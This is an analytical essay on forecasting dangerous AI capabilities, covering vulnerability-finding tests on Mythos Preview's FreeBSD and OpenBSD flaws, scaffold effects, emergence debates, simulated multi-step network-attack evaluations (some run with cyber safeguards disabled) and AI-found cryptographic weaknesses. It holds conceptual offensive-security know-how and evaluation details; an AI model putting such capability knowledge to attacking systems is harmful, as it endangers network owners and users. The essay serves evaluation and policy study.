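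The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that general-purpose agents can already choose and operate some specialised biological tools, which may reduce the expertise a user needs. Suppose a design tool dates from 2025 and a frontier model can first operate it for a novice in 2027. Specialists would have the capability in 2025, but the novice would get it only in 2027, through the frontier model. For the risk from novices, the claim about frontier models may therefore hold even where a specialised model had the capability first.

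### Software built around the model

FunSearch is an early example of a now common arrangement, a model inside a scaffold. A good scaffold can make a capability appear a whole generation of models earlier. The UK AI Security Institute compared the strongest model at each date in a plain set-up with the best combination of model and scaffold, using SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks. In late 2024 the scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even a new generation of models in the plain set-up did not match the best combination from the generation before, so anyone who tested only plain models would have dated these abilities too late. The gap has recently narrowed, though the Institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy.

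Someone other than the model's developer can build the scaffold. In February 2026 the leading entry on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, was a system Johan Land had built around existing models, as Land described that June. In such cases the capability still depends on a frontier model, but the model's developer may not be the first to know about it, because tests run before release can't include scaffolds that others build later.

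A test by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, seems at first to be a better counterexample, because the leading model was open-weight. The test concerned one class of flaw, in which a web application hands over a record without checking whether the person asking is allowed to see it. Semgrep scored each model by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall R (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

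F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In a security task in Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, scored 39%. The best Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored 37%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 20%. On these numbers, GLM-5.2 beat the leading models at this task, although it was not the strongest model overall.

The lead is too small to be strong evidence. Semgrep warned that the result came from one task, one dataset and one run, and the models did not all use the same software. In the same test, the frontier model GPT-5.5 reached 61%, far ahead of GLM-5.2, when run inside Semgrep's own scaffold. The scaffold first lists the places in an application where such flaws can occur, then directs the model to them.

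The ranking also changed in Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), published two months later. GLM-5.2 scored 26.8%, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 36.4% and the newer Opus 5 at 51.0%, but still slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview found fewer of these flaws than GLM-5.2, but Semgrep could run it only inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and scored it by a different method. Semgrep also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold between three scaffolds. A two-point difference between models in different scaffolds is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better.

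Reliability also matters. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) scanned its hardest codebase, which contained 27 known flaws of this class, five times with each model. The open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found about seven of them at least once. Claude Opus 4.8 found only four, but nearly the same ones every time. An attacker who can check many leads might prefer Kimi, while a company that wants a dependable scanner might prefer Opus. All five models, open and closed, missed the same 19 flaws.

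### Could small models find what Claude Mythos Preview found?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it published several of the flaws the model had found, and two of them became test cases. One, in the operating system FreeBSD, is fairly simple: a program copies data from the network into a fixed space without checking that it fits. The other, which had survived in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, is much subtler because it depends on very large numbers wrapping round so that two contradictory conditions both seem to hold.

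Within two days, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE gave the relevant code to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. He reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. One of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Many commentators took this as proof that Mythos Preview had done nothing new.

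Fort's claim was narrower, since he had isolated the faulty function before the models saw it. For OpenBSD, he also told the models to consider numbers wrapping round, as the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview, in effect, to find a flaw in a program, with separate runs starting from different files. Two other security companies then tried approaches between Fort's and Anthropic's. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) used a simple request to find the vulnerability, while Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had each model divide the file into pieces and then sent a separate agent to each piece.

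| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, eight cheap models | The faulty function, with context or hints | All eight recognised it | One explained it fully |
| Semgrep, three closed and two open models | The whole file | None described it correctly; GPT-5.4 came closest, in 2 of 8 runs | None described it correctly |
| Semgrep, the same models | The faulty function, without hints | The three closed models recognised it every time; one open model usually did | Opus 4.6 explained it fully in 1 of 8 runs |
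| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | The whole file, which the model first divided | Both found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |

The most informative entry is Opus 4.6, which failed eight times out of eight when given the whole OpenBSD file and a simple request, but succeeded three times out of three with Vidoc Security's procedure. The ability to find this flaw in a given file therefore existed before Mythos Preview, in an earlier frontier model with the right software. These results support Fort's view that the system around the model matters a great deal, but not the idea that small models had the ability first.

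Even Vidoc Security started from files it knew contained a flaw, but real searches start without that knowledge. Carlini and colleagues say the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

False alarms make the search harder. Fort gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, according to a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a model that reported every faulty function and two thirds of the sound ones would produce 6,670 reports, of which 10 would be right. The real false-alarm rate should be lower, because a corrected function looks unusually like a faulty one, but someone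 would still have to check the reports. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time on both versions, so cheap models don't inevitably raise false alarms.

Fort has since said, in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, that AISLE's system found six confirmed flaws in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, after Mythos Preview had found only one and the maintainers had fixed it. If he is right, Mythos Preview was not the best at finding flaws in curl. But AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the result can't be credited to small models.

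None of these tests covered the capability in the table, which is building a working exploit. Fort asked the models how they might exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible plans, but he did not run any of the plans, and Vidoc Security did not attempt the full attack. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploiting them. Even after Semgrep's result with GLM-5.2, its chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos Preview at generating exploits. All of these companies sell security products or AI models, but Dennison's remark counts for more than most because he was playing down his own company's headline.

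### How the search for capabilities biases the dates

Evaluators usually test frontier models first, which makes new capabilities seem to appear there first more often than they do. Suppose five of ten new capabilities appear first in smaller models. If testers examine every frontier model but notice only one of those five early cases, they will credit frontier models with the other nine capabilities. Fort's experiment shows how this can happen, since he gave the FreeBSD and OpenBSD code to cheap models only after Anthropic had announced what was in it.

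Secrecy mostly has the opposite effect. Frontier developers have capabilities in private before they announce them, so the true dates are earlier than the public ones. This would strengthen the claim if only frontier developers kept secrets, but drug companies, security firms and intelligence agencies may also have capable systems, some of them specialised, that nobody outside has tested.

Some abilities are also discovered late because nobody was looking for them. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to build exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* similarly quotes Zhipu AI as saying that GLM-5.3's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. A developer with fewer testers could easily miss such an ability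 until users found it.

If a capability is discovered late, its first appearance moves back to an older model. This weakens the claim only if that model was behind the frontier in its own time. The late discovery of step-by-step reasoning did not weaken it, because the effect showed up mainly in the largest models of the day. Future discoveries may be less favourable. Companies withdraw their old closed models, but anyone can keep testing old open-weight models for years, so new methods will reveal more about the open-weight ones.

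### What would refute the claim?

The claim is false if it covers every kind of AI model, because AlphaFold 2 and the phage genomes are counterexamples. It could still be true of general-purpose models. A counterexample to that narrower claim would be a dangerous capability in a general-purpose model that was clearly behind the frontier, at a time when no frontier model had it.

In a convincing test, the testers would rank the models on general ability beforehand, leaving out the skill being tested, to avoid circularity. They would then give old open-weight models and closed models of the same date the same budgets and choice of scaffolds. For software flaws, they should supply whole programs without hints, count false alarms, and use only flaws that became public after the models finished training.

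One clear case of a smaller model leading would show that frontier models do not always come first. To show that they do not usually come first, researchers would need to choose a list of capabilities in advance and find smaller models ahead on at least half of them. Neither Fort's result nor GLM-5.2's meets this standard, because Fort's models had the faulty function picked out for them, and GLM-5.2's lead disappeared when the comparison included other software or a later run. Even if a small model passed a much better test, only the frontier developers would know whether one of their unreleased models could already do the same.

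## Do new capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually?

If new general abilities usually appear first in frontier models, governments know where to look, but they gain time to prepare only if they can see an ability coming. Testers can follow rising scores as an ability gradually improves and start work on safeguards before it becomes dangerous, but the first sign of an ability that arrives suddenly may be a finished model that already has it.

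Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually. They often confuse how steep a gain is with how predictable it is. A change can be both sudden and predictable, as when water freezes abruptly at a known temperature.

### How scoring can produce a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating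 from smaller models.

Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers wrongly suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different design. PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the training compute and no major change of design.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady progress on individual digits therefore appears as a steep rise from almost nothing when only fully correct answers count.

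To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT models' arithmetic. When they counted the errors in each answer, the improvement with size became smooth. When they kept the strict scoring but set many more problems, even the small models beat chance, which was not visible on shorter tests. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the claimed examples. Over 92% of its emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

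This explains much of the steepness, but it doesn't make the jumps predictable. Forecasting when a model will pass a test requires knowing how its accuracy on each digit will improve and how the test converts that accuracy into a score. Wei and colleagues had already found six tasks on which models assigned a rising probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat, but they still could not predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the reply had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

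### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some jumps in capability remain when the scoring method changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on sums with more digits than any in their training data. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add long numbers and one that had not. The groups stayed distinct when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

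The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Training only one model of each size would probably have shown a sudden jump at the size where most models began to succeed. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and continued training each copy. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while others scored close to zero. With a version three times as large, every copy learned the format.

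Luck may therefore affect which developer gets a capability first. A model may be able to learn a skill at a much smaller size than most models need, so a follower could occasionally acquire it before a frontier developer. However, the larger models in these experiments still succeeded more often.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when abilities appear during training, using models with 14 to 410 million parameters and simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then shot up between two saved copies of the model. This happened at different times in different training runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

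The rise coincided with a change in attention, which determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that something inside the model really had changed quickly.

However, these models are far smaller than frontier models, and their tasks are elementary. Building a software exploit presumably requires many elementary skills. If each skill arrives abruptly but at a different time, a model's overall ability to build exploits can still grow smoothly.

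### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

Many real tasks are all-or-nothing, so a jump in scores that comes from strict scoring can still be a jump in what people can do with a model. One such task is The Last Ones, one of two simulated network attacks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. It has 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete it.

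If a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt, then the model finishes all 32 steps with probability p³² and completes p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps on average.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the average number of steps completed triples, while a complete attack becomes 21 times as likely. An attacker who can try repeatedly becomes dangerous earlier. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one complete attack is 29% when each step has a 90% chance of success, and 88% when each step has a 95% chance.

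In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula but warn that its assumptions are too simple. In their experiments, many models became less accurate as a task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The formula also ignores that models can notice an error and try again. Even so, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant rate of decline with task length fit the results better than two other simple descriptions in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success fell more sharply beyond a certain length.

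The number of independent obstacles matters too. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones. If a model that gets through the hard part of a milestone nearly always completes the rest, the exponent should be closer to 9 than to 32. Success rates of 90%, 95% and 99% per milestone would then give 39%, 63% and 91% for the whole attack, a much gentler rise than with 32 independent steps.

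The real results are fairly close to the simple formula's predictions. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Under the formula, those averages imply success rates per step of about 95.3% and 97.6%, which would mean the failure rate per step halved. The formula then predicts that, in ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 would finish about two and Mythos Preview between four and five. Opus 4.6 actually finished none and Mythos Preview three. Both models may have fallen short because a few steps were much harder than the rest, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure.

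A later version of Mythos Preview finished six attempts in ten. By the formula, going from three in ten to six in ten requires the success rate per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%. This change came between two versions of one model, so jumps don't reliably coincide with the release of a new model.

### Smooth and abrupt measures of the same progress

Measures of AI progress in 2026 can look gradual or sudden depending on what they count.

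| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 158.6 (March 2026) | 162.5 (June 2026) |
| The Last Ones, average steps | 16 of 32 (Opus 4.6) | 22 of 32 (Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 0 of 10 (Opus 4.6) | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 (two versions of Mythos Preview) |
| Zero Energy, complete attacks | None (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
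| ARC-AGI-3, best score on the standard software | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From 2025 to June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at that rate.

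A small gain on the index can come with a large gain on a particular task. GPT-5.4 scores 156.5 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, a difference within the index's margin of error and equal to about two months of progress on the trend. GPT-5.4 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it three times. Some of this could be chance, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time. Small tests can make an ability look newer than it is, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with arithmetic.

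The same distinction helps resolve a dispute about Mythos Preview. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued in May 2026 that the model was near the general trend. Epoch AI estimated that it had a seven-month lead, but that estimate was mostly about building exploits, so both can be right. The general index gives Marcus some support, since other models' records that spring were close to the existing trend line. For someone defending a network, though, the lead in building exploits matters more.

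ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best score rose by more than 62 percentage points in six months, with the same standard software around the models. Six months is too long to call this a single jump, but a score near zero in March gave almost no information about how soon models would be able to handle the games. When every model scores near zero, the test can't show which ones are close to succeeding.

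The most abrupt recent case involves Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's network that AISI built after models had begun to solve The Last Ones. It has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had taken five months to build the network and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

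The forecast was wrong, but the test was also easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test also had no human defenders, and the only goal was to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. These flaws make it hard to say what the models could do to a real company, but they do much less to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors did not.

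The two successful models still differ on continuous measures such as time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Success rates alone don't show this further improvement, which makes repeated attacks considerably cheaper.

The computing power a model uses during an attempt also affects when a capability seems to appear. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on The Last Ones and a second simulated network. Each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same amount of further progress, with no sign of levelling off.

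### Doubling times for cyber tasks

Time horizons are another way to follow a trend. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method. Testers give a model tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a human expert would need, and fit a curve of success rate against length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

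The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has quickly had to revise its estimate of how fast AI cyber capabilities are growing. Its first trends report found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, with a doubling time of at most eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that by December AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

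Revisions like these can move a forecast by years. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks 80% of the time. Reaching eight-hour tasks from there requires 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the older rate (until early 2029) or 23 months at the newer one (until late summer 2027). These dates are rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on AISI's trend line. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt.

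The test is now too easy to measure how capable the strongest models are. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, partly to keep success rates low enough to compare. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The trend may have sped up just as the test became unable to measure it. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for software tasks, which is some independent evidence of a fast pace.

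### How much warning can forecasts give?

The overall capability of frontier models has recently been fairly easy to forecast. On Epoch AI's current figures, extending a line through the scores of o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a best score of 162.4 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

Such a forecast works only while the trend continues. Models that don't reason before answering have improved by about six points a year. Extending that rate from the best of them in September 2024 gives a forecast of about 143 for June 2026, but Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that level in March 2025. The forecast was more than a year late because reasoning models arrived, although progress was smooth before then and has been smooth since.

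Forecasting which task will become possible next is much harder, partly because the answer depends on what counts as success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though both doubled in about 205 days. At that pace, a model that can do a task half the time would be followed 14 to 18 months later by one that can do it 80% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying would not need to wait for the more reliable model.

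Task length is also a weak guide to any particular task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He later concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curves of success rate against task length can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate.

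Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model with a four-hour horizon may therefore nearly always succeed at one four-hour task and nearly always fail at another. Its horizon can rise predictably while testers have no way to know which failed tasks it will later complete.

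Partial progress on a specific task can give a better warning. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but testers could have concluded from its average of 16 steps, using the simple formula, that a complete attack was within reach. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview in April, so even a tester who drew this conclusion on release day would have had about two months' warning. Testers also need to think of the task beforehand and be able to break it into steps, which is difficult for a test like Zero Energy, where the models had to find their own way in.

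AISI says its trends do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. A government can reasonably plan for the general level of capability it expects in a year or two, with a wide margin for new methods. If it waits for a model to pass a specific test of dangerous capabilities before starting work, it may get a few months' notice from partial scores, or none. A few months may be enough to change a company's access rules, but not to build a safeguard that takes years.

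## How long does a new capability stay inside the company that built it?

Partial scores can warn of a new capability, but at first only the developer's own staff can test the model and see them. The staff examine a newly trained model, may use it for months in their own programming and research, and sometimes let a few outside testers try it before any customer does. The public release therefore comes after a period of internal use, and outsiders seldom know when that period began.

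### How few intervals are on record

Developers rarely publish the date a model finished training or staff began using it, so outsiders have to count from the earliest trace of the model they can find in a document. Anderljung and colleagues dated DeepMind's Gopher this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced the model. On 7 August, Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, so some work with the model was already under way. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the first customers' access to early September.

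| Model | Earliest trace | What ended the interval | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2020 | Announcement, December 2021 | About 12 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Access for selected organisations, 7 April 2026 | One to five weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Access for selected organisations, from 3 September 2026 | About four weeks |

Three intervals are far too few for a meaningful average, and each is a minimum because the model existed before the first evidence of it. Gopher's interval also ends with an announcement that gave nobody access to the model.

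Even a longer list would probably underestimate how long models are used internally. An average of completed intervals leaves out models that are never released, although these stay inside the company longest. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes one such case, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release OpenAI abandoned. The models with early traces are also unusual, since companies tend to mention unreleased work when they have a breakthrough to announce or a danger to report.

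Governments may know more, but it is unclear how much. A June 2026 executive order directs US national security agencies to create classified tests of AI hacking ability. But Defense One (2026) reported that an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would not disclose whether any developer had given the agency access to an unreleased system.

### Results that come out before the model

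Developers sometimes publish what a model has produced without releasing the model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Neither affected systems in use. The day after publication, the cryptographer Matthew Green still called the model unreleased in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), although selected organisations had been using it for sixteen weeks.

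Checking such results can take longer than finding them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, although human experts had reviewed the scheme for over two years. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude needed about a week for the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident in it. A careful developer may therefore keep a result private for weeks because it doesn't yet know whether the result is right.

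Warning the people affected takes time too. The newsletter qtonicquantum says that Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, which gave them four to eight weeks' notice before publication on 28 July. They withdrew the scheme within 17 hours of publication. Disclosure was about as easy here as it can be, because HAWK was only a candidate for a standard and nobody had to replace it in working systems.

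OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) is a much larger release of the same kind. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, the same one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) mentions a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects, and says the Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure.

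So 722 is the number of manuscripts, and the number of established theorems is smaller, or at least unknown. Even a Lean proof shows only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, and mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement matches the manuscript's claim. Still, the release is good evidence that OpenAI had a model with remarkable mathematical ability by September. But outsiders can't measure how often the model fails or how much human help it needs without access to it.

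### The lattice papers of 30 November

This gap between insiders and outsiders caused a public scare in cryptography. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody has built one that large, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already issued replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient.

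On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is faster than any earlier method for very large keys, but much slower for keys of the size people use. Anthropic tried to turn it into a practical attack and failed.

An algorithm can be better in theory but useless in practice because the number of steps it takes may grow slowly from a very high starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2⁷²⁹, so nobody would use the new one. At n = 16,384, the new attack is faster, with 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but neither could ever finish. The new attack's growth is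 called quasi-polynomial, and this kind of growth surprised cryptographers because they had expected the number of steps needed to attack these lattices to rise much faster.

A panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the real algorithm. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the two standards, and that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the same figure as a 302-digit number. Anthropic found no improved attack for ordinary computers.

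Even so, Anthropic said that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but still recommends moving to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers could break the older systems. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan praised Anthropic for testing lattices and saw no cause for panic about banking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more worried, because the pace of AI discoveries in mathematics made him doubt that such weaknesses would stay theoretical.

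### Was the lattice result secret for too long?

The documented period of secrecy is short. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’* reports that an Anthropic employee posted the 283-page main paper to a group of about 20 cryptographers on 15 November, asking them to share it only with close collaborators. Publication came fifteen days later. How long Anthropic had the result before 15 November is not public.

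Even a small group had trouble keeping the secret. Rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, an older system that protects much of the internet and does not use lattices, and Elon Musk repeated them to his nearly 240 million followers. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew of Anthropic's paper from a briefing, posted its title in scrambled form on 29 November, apparently to prove later that he had known it. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning.

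Several outside experts blamed Anthropic. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said that because the result had no immediate implications for online security, there was "little reason to keep it secret for ...". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) why reassuring the public had been left to people like him. Meanwhile, security staff at some companies had lost sleep and spent money preparing for a break of RSA, which Anthropic had not found in its lattice work.

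Murray's objection is strong as far as the paper itself goes, because flaws are usually held back so that somebody can repair them first, and here there was nothing to repair. Two weeks of expert review before publication still seems reasonable for a difficult 283-page proof, particularly since a mistaken announcement could have led organisations to abandon good standards. Anthropic's silence after the rumours started is harder to excuse, because the company could have said, without publishing any of the proof, that the lattice paper threatened no system in use. Aaronson said so on his blog three days before publication.

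### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

A second disclosure, about different mathematics, followed within days. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public.

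| | Lattice result | Weaknesses in cryptography in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What it concerns | Problems behind two post-quantum standards | Older cryptography that the new standards would replace |
| Danger today | None in practice | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
| Who knew beforehand | Selected cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
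| First public account | Full papers on 30 November | NSA advisory on 2 December, then the joint statement |

The companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The government did not name the affected systems either (InfoCom, *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία*, 2026).

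On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It asked them to list where they use vulnerable algorithms, decide which to replace first, and isolate and monitor any systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement with two other US agencies, it said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread.

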